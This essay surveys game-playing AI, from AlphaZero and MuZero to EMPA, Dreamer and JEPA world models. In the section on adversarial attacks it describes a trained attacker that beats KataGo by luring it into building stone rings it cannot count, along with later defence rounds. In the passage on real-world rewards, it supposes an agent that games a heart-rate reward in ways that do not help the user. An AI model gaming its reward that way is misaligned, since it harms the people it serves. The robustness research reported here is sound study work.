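Earlier champion programs depended on knowledge that people put into them. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a formula of about 8,000 terms that grandmasters helped tune. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) reports that it took its openings from more than 700,000 grandmaster games. AlphaZero had no such help and began by playing at random. Within 24 hours, it was beating the best programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

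### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a training loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. The network takes in a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimate of every move along the line.
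3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often.
4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and records who won.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's preferences, and its values closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays the next games.

The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training the network on those moves improves its own choices, so the next search starts from better first guesses.

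In step 2 the program needs a way to decide which line to follow. The basic formula comes from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented a few weeks earlier. At each position, the search follows the move *a* with the highest score:

```
score(a) = Q(a) + C × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))
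```

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a. P(a) is the probability the network assigned to the move, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The total is the number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and C is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions, and the second favours moves that the network rated as probable but the search has hardly tried.

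Suppose there are three moves, the search has made 25 visits, and C is 1. The square root of 25 is 5, which gives these scores:

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.30 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The search follows move C because it has tried C only twice, even though C has the lowest average value. If the network gives the new position a value of 0.15, C's average falls to 0.35 and its score to about 0.60, so the next simulation follows B.

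Training in step 5 reduces a single number, the loss:

```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²
```

z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and v is the value the network predicted. If the network predicted 0.6 and the player lost, the first term is 2.56, whereas a draw would make it 0.36. The second term is smallest when π(a), the share of the search's visits that went to each move, matches p(a), the network's probability for that move. The last term penalises large weights (θ), which discourages the network from memorising its training positions.

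No person tells the network which moves are good. The only outside information it gets is the rules, including how the winner is decided.

Search also matters after training. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 when it simply played the move its network gave the highest probability, and 5,185 with search. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, so even a very well trained network was far weaker without search.

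### Removing the human games, then the rules

The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 was first trained on human games. One network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict which player would win.

AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks and used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training.

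AlphaZero then dropped some devices that suited only Go, such as treating rotated boards as equivalent, and used almost identical settings for Go, chess and shogi. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games under fairer conditions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits it as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

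AlphaZero's method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi. The chess network learned from 44 million games. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so the network learned from about 240 times as many. This is a clear example of the critics' third premise, that trained networks use experience poorly.

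The designers still gave AlphaZero a perfect copy of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move it considered in its search. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaced the rules inside the search with three learned functions. The first turns the program's observations into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third gives the move probabilities and the value, as AlphaZero's network does.

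MuZero therefore has a world model that nobody programmed. Training only requires the model to predict rewards, values and good moves correctly, so its hidden state need not resemble a board and can leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions. The game environment still supplies the legal moves in the actual position and the final result, but within the search MuZero relies on its own model.

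With its learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, the learned model worked as well as the true rules, even in searches about a hundred times longer than in training. On Atari video games, the benefit of extra search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate there. MuZero is good evidence that a machine can learn a usable model of a game by playing it. But it too started again for every game, so nothing it learned about planning in chess could help it with Go.

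KataGo, a later open-source Go program trained much like AlphaZero, practised on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, and one network plays on all of them. This partly answers Marcus and Davis's complaint that AlphaGo could not cope with a different board. But KataGo's developer had to anticipate the change and include it in the training, whereas a person can adjust to it on the spot.

### Chess concepts inside the network

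In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, Marcus and Davis also say that AlphaGo has no idea what a "stone" or a "board" is. That is probably true of stones as physical objects, since the program never encountered any. Researchers have been able to test the separate question of whether such a program forms concepts *within* the game.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) began with concepts that chess programmers had already defined precisely, such as king safety and piece mobility. They used tests called probes to check whether a weighted sum of the activity inside AlphaZero's network could reproduce each concept across many positions. They ran the probes on every layer and at many stages of training.

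The probes found many of the concepts in the network. They often recovered them more accurately from the inner layers than from the raw description of the board, which suggests that the network was computing something closely related. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces best predicted the network's judgement of a position, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way. Human beginners also tend to count pieces before they learn to worry about their king, though the network did not simply repeat the history of human chess.

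Probes show that a concept correlates with activity in the network, but not that the network uses the concept to choose its moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this well-known weakness. The match between the network's activity and human concepts was also incomplete, so AlphaZero's version of a concept may differ from the human one in unusual positions.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for concepts that people did not yet have. They searched AlphaZero's network activity for patterns associated with the plans it chose. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn from examples of it and it contained something absent from human games. They then made chess puzzles from these patterns. In one, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other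 side of the board.

Four top grandmasters tried such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and were then better at finding the moves it would play. The sample is very small, and some of the gain could have come from practice with this unusual type of puzzle. Still, the result suggests that AlphaZero had learned something more general than a list of positions, because the players could apply what they learned from the examples to other puzzles. It also shows how efficiently people learn, since the grandmasters, with a lifetime of chess behind them, needed only a few examples of ideas that AlphaZero had extracted from tens of millions of games.

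Self-play can teach subtle ideas before simple ones. A ladder in Go is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture some stones and the other keeps extending them to escape, in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, after much subtler ideas about openings and territory.

### The ring that KataGo could not see

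Go players take turns placing stones. The empty points directly next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. Counting liberties is one of the first things beginners learn.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but could not see its weights. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained the attacker again.

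The second attack was far more serious. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then fills in the ring's liberties. KataGo does nothing to save the ring. Its estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82 percent of 50 games at a million simulations per move and 72 percent of another 50 at ten million. Running ten million simulations would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

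The attacker is otherwise a poor player. *Human games*, a web page by the same team, reports that a novice on the team beat the attacker convincingly. The attacker was at some disadvantage because its search was based on the wrong assumption that the novice would play like KataGo, but a strong player would hardly have lost for that reason.

People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other players have since used the attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

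David Wu, who wrote KataGo, has proposed an explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from nearby points. To count the liberties of a long chain, the network has to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the chain has ends, but in a ring the total can keep circulating and count the same liberties again, so that a group close to capture appears to have plenty. When Wu edited such a position to break the ring and left the rest of the situation unchanged, KataGo's mistake disappeared. He also estimates that large, vulnerable rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. Miscounting them therefore has almost no effect on the network's results in self-play.

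Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested part of this explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points can exchange information directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker still beat it 78 percent of the time with a ring of stones, so convolution is not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never discover a weakness that both sides share.

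KataGo had learned a regularity that holds in nearly every game, but not the general rule, which is to count each empty point once, whatever the group's shape. Scientific American reported that Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

People have such faults too, and nearly everyone fails the problem about the king and the ace. No human champion has had to face an opponent who could consult a frozen copy of the champion's brain millions of times. The clearer difference is that people can correct such faults quickly. They overcame the illusory inferences after learning a short procedure, and a Go player can learn in a minute to watch for rings.

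### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions that already contained such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of games against an updated KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng and colleagues also attacked later versions of KataGo. A new attacker that used a larger, oblong ring won 56 percent of games against a network from May 2024, even at 65,536 simulations per move, although that network had trained on ring positions for much longer. They also found an unrelated weakness in a slightly earlier version, which would give away two stones for nothing when the rules forbade it to recapture. Exploiting this won 91 percent of games at 512 simulations per move but worked less well against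 deeper search.

They also ran nine rounds of attack and defence, in which KataGo learned to beat each new attacker before the next one trained against it. By the end KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth, which it had not yet trained against, won 42 percent of games at 65,536 simulations per move. A separate attacker that had not trained in any of the earlier rounds won 81 percent at 512 simulations, using less than 5 percent as much training computation as KataGo.

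The defences did make attacks harder. That last attacker won only 4 percent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and that methods which train against many different opponents might do better than plain self-play. But they did not find that KataGo generalised the way a person does. Human players see only slight differences between the successive rings and find them equally easy to handle, while KataGo had to learn them almost case by case.

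### From many games to any task

Defenders of this route accept that AlphaZero was narrow, but attribute this to its narrow environment. The computer scientist David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects, set out the theory with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. Even if a squirrel's only goal is to get enough food, its environment requires it to have the perception to recognise nuts, the memory to find those it buried and the social skill to deal with rival squirrels. Similarly, training rewarded AlphaZero only for winning, and it acquired a wealth of chess knowledge as a result. They argue that general intelligence could emerge from a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment.

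The obvious difficulty is the amount of experience this would take. Evolution arguably did something similar, but needed hundreds of millions of years. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn, and leave that to future research. KataGo suggests a second difficulty, which is that an agent learns from reward only what its environment tests, and self-play almost never tested rings of stones. A defender can answer that this confirms the theory, since a richer set of opponents would have forced KataGo to learn the missing concept, but the theory then depends on the environment being rich enough.

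*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates landscapes, objects and games. A game might require the player to bring a purple pyramid next to a yellow sphere, or to keep an opponent in sight. The final agents had trained on 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind then tested them on games written by people and kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents made some progress on nearly all of these games without further training. When they had no working strategy, they often moved objects around until something worked.

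*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also from DeepMind, describes a successor called AdA that had to discover hidden rules. In some tasks, two objects turn into a third when they touch, and AdA needs the third one to earn its reward. AdA got several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones, but its weights stayed fixed. Its training had rewarded it for its total performance over all the attempts, so it could do better by experimenting first and using the findings later. On 30 new hand-designed tasks, AdA improved across attempts about as quickly as human players, within a few minutes. Larger networks and a larger pool of training tasks both made it adapt better.

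AdA is the best evidence that scaling game-playing systems could lead to general intelligence. It worked out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of trials and acted on it, which critics say such systems cannot do. It learned this ability through large-scale reinforcement learning. By Chollet's measure of intelligence, it did well on these tasks.

But all of the tasks came from one family. People had designed the physics, the shapes, the controls and the way rules combine objects, and these were the same in training and testing. A human player comes to XLand for the first time, whereas AdA had practised there for billions of steps. Success on new tasks within XLand therefore shows that wider training brings wider ability, but not that the ability extends beyond what the generator can produce, for instance to a task with unfamiliar controls and no coloured shapes. To handle *any* task this way,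 somebody would have to write a generator that covers the world, which is very close to the hand-building that Sutton warns against.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continuously from the real world over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a science agent from the measured strength of a new material. Silver and Sutton concede that self-play programs never bridged the gap between simulations, which have clear rules and exact rewards, and reality, which has neither. They also think that when developers of language models turned to human data, they gave up a program's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems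 by practising with an automatic checker.

In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues had a program find its own learning rule from the experience of many agents in many environments. The rule did better than hand-designed ones on the Atari games used to find it, and also worked well in environments not used in the search. Adding more varied environments improved it further. This kind of generality is more promising than AlphaZero's because it transfers a way of learning rather than skill at one game, though agents that use the rule must still train on each new task. By early 2026, Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build agents that learn from their own experience without relying on human data.

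The step from games to any task is still the weak part of the case for scaling. In the board games that Epstein describes, both players know the rules and can see the whole position, every move has one predictable result, and the rules decide who has won. Few jobs have even two of these features. A measurable reward may also be the wrong one. For example, an agent rewarded for lowering its user's heart rate may find ways to do so that don't help the user. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust the reward over time, which is sensible but makes the system rely on human judgement again.

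Slow feedback is another obstacle. AlphaZero played about 1,350 games of chess a second during training. A health assistant would have to wait weeks to find out whether its advice had worked, and a mistake could hurt somebody. Pooling results from a million users would help with common problems, but there would be no such pool for a new company's strategy or a rare disease. For such tasks, an agent would have to learn a great deal from very few attempts or bring knowledge from elsewhere. AlphaZero and MuZero did neither, though AdA learned from few attempts inside a world it already knew.

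## Learning an unfamiliar video game: explicit theories against neural predictors

Simple video games make it easier to compare how much experience people and machines need, because researchers can give both an unfamiliar game and measure how long each takes to learn it. Some researchers have tried to match people by building agents that write a theory of the game as explicit rules. Others train neural networks to predict what will happen next.

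### The Frostbite challenge

In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player jumps between moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo and must enter it before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) presented this game as a challenge for machine learning. Its example of a machine learner was DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action. It is model-free, meaning it has no world model and never predicts what the screen will show next.

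DQN reached human level or better on 29 of the 49 games. On Frostbite, after 924 hours of play, it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. Two improved versions later reached 83 and 96 percent of the professional's score, but they also needed a lot of practice. The first hardly beat random play after two hours and reached 46 percent of the professional's score after 231 hours.

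Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, then tried the game themselves. They watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practised for 15 to 20 minutes. Their best scores were 7,810 and 6,710, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. The trial was informal and both had a stake in the result, but the gap is so large that a fairer test would be unlikely to remove it.

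Lake and colleagues think that people learn so fast because they build a model of the game, working out what the objects are, what they do to each other and what the goal is. People can also use this model to pursue new goals without retraining. A person who has learned Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, touch every floe exactly once or narrowly beat a friend. DQN could do none of this, because it has only learned to predict one particular score.

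A reviewer objected that people and DQN are solving different problems, because a person brings years of experience to the game and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. They think machines should also start with knowledge, beginning with what infants seem to understand about physical objects and other people's goals, which psychologists call core knowledge.

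### Taking away what people already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge matters. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and opens a door. They then made several versions that hid different clues but kept the same layout and solution. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

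| What the new version hid or changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As well as disguised empty space, no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
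| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for saved people a few minutes, but they benefited more from two general assumptions, that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. In the last version, people wandered almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

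To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner on a smaller game altered in similar ways. It learned about equally fast with or without the clues, except that it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because its network is convolutional, which in effect builds in the assumption that similar-looking things are similar.

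Prior knowledge can also mislead players. Dubey and colleagues made a game that showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space between them. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

So the reviewer was largely right about where the human advantage comes from, but knowledge of objects may not account for all of it. The learner needed about 4 million actions for the study's simplest game, which would take a person about 22 hours at normal playing speed. People given no visual clues solved a larger game in 20 minutes, though they still knew about gravity and arrow keys.

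### Breakout with the paddle moved

One way to give a machine this sort of knowledge is to have it learn rules about objects. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that does this for Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The program learns small cause-and-effect rules called schemas, one of which might be that a reward follows when the ball hits a brick of a certain colour. Each schema applies to any objects of the right kind, anywhere on the screen.

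The program looks for a schema that makes no false predictions on the data so far, simplifies it, and then looks for another to cover events the first missed. To choose its actions, it finds the earliest reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the schemas to the moves that would produce it.

Kansky and colleagues trained the program on ordinary Breakout and then changed the layout without further training. They compared it with A3C, a model-free deep learner, which played in one version from the image alone and in another from the image plus labels for the objects. The average scores were:

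| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C with object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that keeps moving | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep in the air, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the standard game, so moving the paddle did not hurt its performance. Object labels helped A3C in two of the four versions, but it remained far behind the Schema Network in all four, which suggests that information about objects is not enough without a way to use it. Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for the standard game in this comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of A3C's weakness came from the changes to the game. They also assumed a vision system that had already found the objects, and their method was limited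 to games without randomness.

### EMPA: a theory of the game, written as a program

The most complete attempt to build the kind of learner that Lake and colleagues had asked for is EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested it on 90 simple games in the style of Atari. EMPA describes each game in a small programming language, the Video Game Description Language. A description has three parts: how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. In plain words, a finished theory might read:

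```
red moves at random
player touches red                      -> player dies
player touches yellow                   -> player picks up yellow
player touches green, carrying nothing  -> player is pushed back
player touches green, carrying yellow   -> green disappears
no green left                           -> player wins
```

A person would recognise a monster, a key and a door, but EMPA is given only their colours. With ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. EMPA handles this many possibilities by learning the three parts separately.

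**Updating beliefs about rules.** EMPA compares candidate rules by Bayes' theorem:

```
P(rules | events)  is proportional to  P(events | rules) × P(rules)
```

Before play begins, all rules are equally probable. If a set of rules explains every collision at a given moment, and everything it predicts happens, the events have a probability of 1 − ε under those rules. Otherwise their probability is ε, a small number. The following example uses two candidate rules for the green object and sets ε at 0.01. Rule A is that green always pushes the player back. Rule B is that it does so unless the player is carrying yellow.

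| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of being pushed back with empty hands | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Updated probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of green disappearing when the player carries yellow | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Updated probability | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first collision doesn't favor either rule, because both predicted it. After the second, Rule A has a weight of 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005 and Rule B has 0.50 × 0.99 = 0.495. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. A third collision with the same result would raise Rule B to 0.9999. In practice, EMPA takes a shortcut by keeping only the most probable rule for each pair of objects, which is Rule A at first. When something contradicts that rule, EMPA adds the simplest condition that would explain the exception.

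**Exploring.** The agent learns this fast only if it causes informative collisions. DQN and similar systems explore by pressing buttons at random, so they would rarely fetch the yellow object and then carry it to the green one. EMPA tries to bring together every two kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch. When the player picks something up, EMPA treats the results of all the player's collisions as uncertain again and retests them. It also tries to remove all the objects of a kind, in case that wins the game.

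**Planning.** EMPA runs its most probable theory as a simulator and searches for a sequence of moves that leads to a goal. It gives extra value to partial progress, such as removing one of several green objects, and to getting closer to a relevant object. It discards imagined situations that contain nothing new. It usually examines up to 1,000 imagined situations before acting, and more if it keeps failing. It replans when its own position, or that of a nearby danger, differs from the prediction.

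Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people, 20 for each game. Objects appeared as plain coloured squares, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape. The researchers measured efficiency as follows:

```
efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / actions taken)
```

In Bait, one of the games, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels within 1,000 actions, about as fast as the typical person, so its efficiency was at least 0.005. Double DQN, a refined version of DQN, took 250,000 actions to finish two levels and never finished the rest. Its efficiency up to that point was about 0.000003, less than 1/1,500 of EMPA's.

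EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games and less efficient on the rest. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 games, though that is a fairly loose standard. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. Rainbow, a stronger related system, did no better on average. EMPA and people touched a deadly object a handful of times before avoiding it, whereas Double DQN typically touched it hundreds or thousands of times.

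The comparison with deep learners is less informative than it appears from these numbers. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, when deep learners are still pressing buttons at random. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not intend the deep learners as serious rivals. The comparison with people is also flawed because it counts actions and ignores thinking time. The games waited for EMPA to choose each move, and EMPA could take up to 24 hours per game, while people had to play in real time.

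The main objection is that the designers built in much of what a player would have to learn. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. The designers also specify which object it controls, whether that object can shoot and which objects are walls. Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA could learn these facts with more computation, which seems plausible. A more serious problem is that the games and EMPA's theories are written in the same language, so EMPA's candidate theories included a correct one for almost every game before play began. The language is also much more specific than core knowledge. It includes 14 possible effects of a collision, such as teleporting and cloning, which describe a family of video games better than they describe anything an infant might know.

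Tsividis and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach would work in environments that fit the agent's language less closely. They hope a richer language and more general program-learning methods would extend it to three-dimensional worlds. Language models can now write a game's rules as ordinary code, which might remove the need for a special language.

### Dreamer: practising in imagination

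A world model can also be a neural network, as in MuZero, which uses its model to choose each move. Dreamer, a series of agents developed in work led by Danijar Hafner, uses its model mainly for practice. An earlier version reached human level on 55 Atari games after learning its behaviour purely inside its model, according to *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), but it needed a lot of real play to build the model.

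Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4 and tested it on Minecraft, an open-ended game of mining and building. Dreamer 4 never practised in the game itself. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in these steps:

1. One network learns to compress each video frame into a short code from which it can rebuild the picture.
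2. A second network learns to predict the next code from the earlier codes and the player's keyboard and mouse actions. This is the world model.
3. The agent learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict when they will get a reward.
4. Starting from moments in the recordings, the agent chooses actions and the world model generates what would follow. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to more predicted reward than expected, and less likely if they lead to less.

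Step 4 lets the agent improve on the people it imitated. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. No earlier agent had found diamonds by learning only from recordings. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find one. An agent built on Gemma 3, Google's model for text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of its games by imitation alone.

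Dreamer 4 also had help with its strategy. In its training, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.3 percent, so a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for only about 5 percent of an immediate one. A diamond 24,000 steps away would count for practically nothing. The researchers divided the work into shorter tasks, and a fixed list determined which one the agent attempted next.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's model separately by asking a person to play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best rival model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed into other items. Explicit rules would prevent such errors, as in EMPA's simulator, which keeps an exact count of what the player is carrying.

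A further experiment is evidence that the model had learned something general. The researchers trained it on video from all three of Minecraft's worlds but showed it the players' actions in only one. It could still predict the effects of actions in the other two, which look very different. Its predictions there improved by 76 or 80 percent, depending on the measure, of what they would have if it had seen the actions in all three worlds. The network mostly behaved as if it had a rule that pressing a key has the same effect in every world, although nobody had written one down.

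### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun thinks a model that has to generate every pixel wastes computation on details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead turns each image into an embedding, a short list of numbers, and predicts the embedding of the next image. The embedding can therefore leave out details that don't help prediction.

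This creates a problem called collapse. If the network gives every image the same embedding, its predictions are always perfect and completely useless. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, deal with it by adding a penalty to the training loss:

```
loss = (distance between predicted and actual embedding)² + 0.1 × penalty
```

The penalty is lowest when the embeddings of different images follow a bell curve in every direction, which stops the network from giving every image the same embedding. Earlier systems prevented this with more complicated methods or used a pretrained image network instead of training their own.

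LeWorldModel learns from recordings of actions and their results, without any rewards. A person gives it a picture of the goal. The program generates random sequences of actions, predicts the embedding each would lead to, keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's embedding, and tries variations on them. After carrying out the first few actions, it plans again from a new image, because small prediction errors add up over a long sequence.

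The model has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained vision networks, with competitive results. Its prediction errors were unusually large for physically implausible events, so they could be used to detect such events. Psychologists test infants' knowledge of objects in much the same way, by checking whether impossible events surprise them. But the model's tasks were simple, such as pushing a block into position or moving between two rooms, and the recordings it learned from had to cover how each environment behaves.

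Larger systems have had some success outside simulation. Transformer describes a robot that used Meta's V-JEPA 2 to move unfamiliar objects on command. According to *VJEPA* (2026), which discusses this work, the model first trained on internet video and then needed only light training on actions. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a single model that can either choose actions directly or plan by comparing their predicted results.

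*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". LeCun's proposal goes further than anything built so far, with predictions at several levels and timescales so that an agent could plan a journey without imagining every footstep. There is better evidence for the narrower idea that predicting representations works better than reconstructing pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study which found that a video model's internal states became informative about actions because the model learned to predict, not because it learned to reconstruct.

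### Atari in two hours

Neural networks have also become much quicker to learn the games on which Lake and colleagues criticised them. Researchers now use a benchmark called Atari 100k, in which an agent gets 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. As *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) sets out, they usually report a human-normalised score:

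```
score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)
```

A score of 100 percent therefore equals the person's score. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that this person is the same professional tester whose scores were compared with DQN's.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, adapted MuZero to this limit and called the result EfficientZero. Its median score was 109 percent, slightly better than DQN's on the same games, with one five-hundredth of the data. The most important change was to also train the world model to predict EfficientZero's own internal representation of the next screen, because the signals that train MuZero's model provide little information when play is short. This idea is very close to LeCun's. Without the change, the median fell to 34 percent.

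The next table compares several agents after two hours of play, using figures from *EfficientZero V2* (2024).

| Agent | World model | Mean score | Median score | Points in Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | yes | 56% | 23% | 255 |
| Dreamer 3 | yes | 112% | 49% | 909 |
| EfficientZero | yes | 194% | 109% | 296 |
| BBF | no | 225% | 92% | 2,385 |
| EfficientZero V2 | yes | 243% | 129% | 1,136 |
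| Professional tester | – | 100% | 100% | 4,335 |

Deep learners have caught up with a person who has practised for the same time on the typical game, but not on Frostbite. There, EfficientZero got 7 percent of the professional's points, EfficientZero V2 got 26 percent and BBF got 55 percent. Ullman and Tenenbaum beat the professional's average within 20 minutes. In Private Eye, a detective game in which rewards are rare, the professional scored 69,571 and EfficientZero V2 scored 100.

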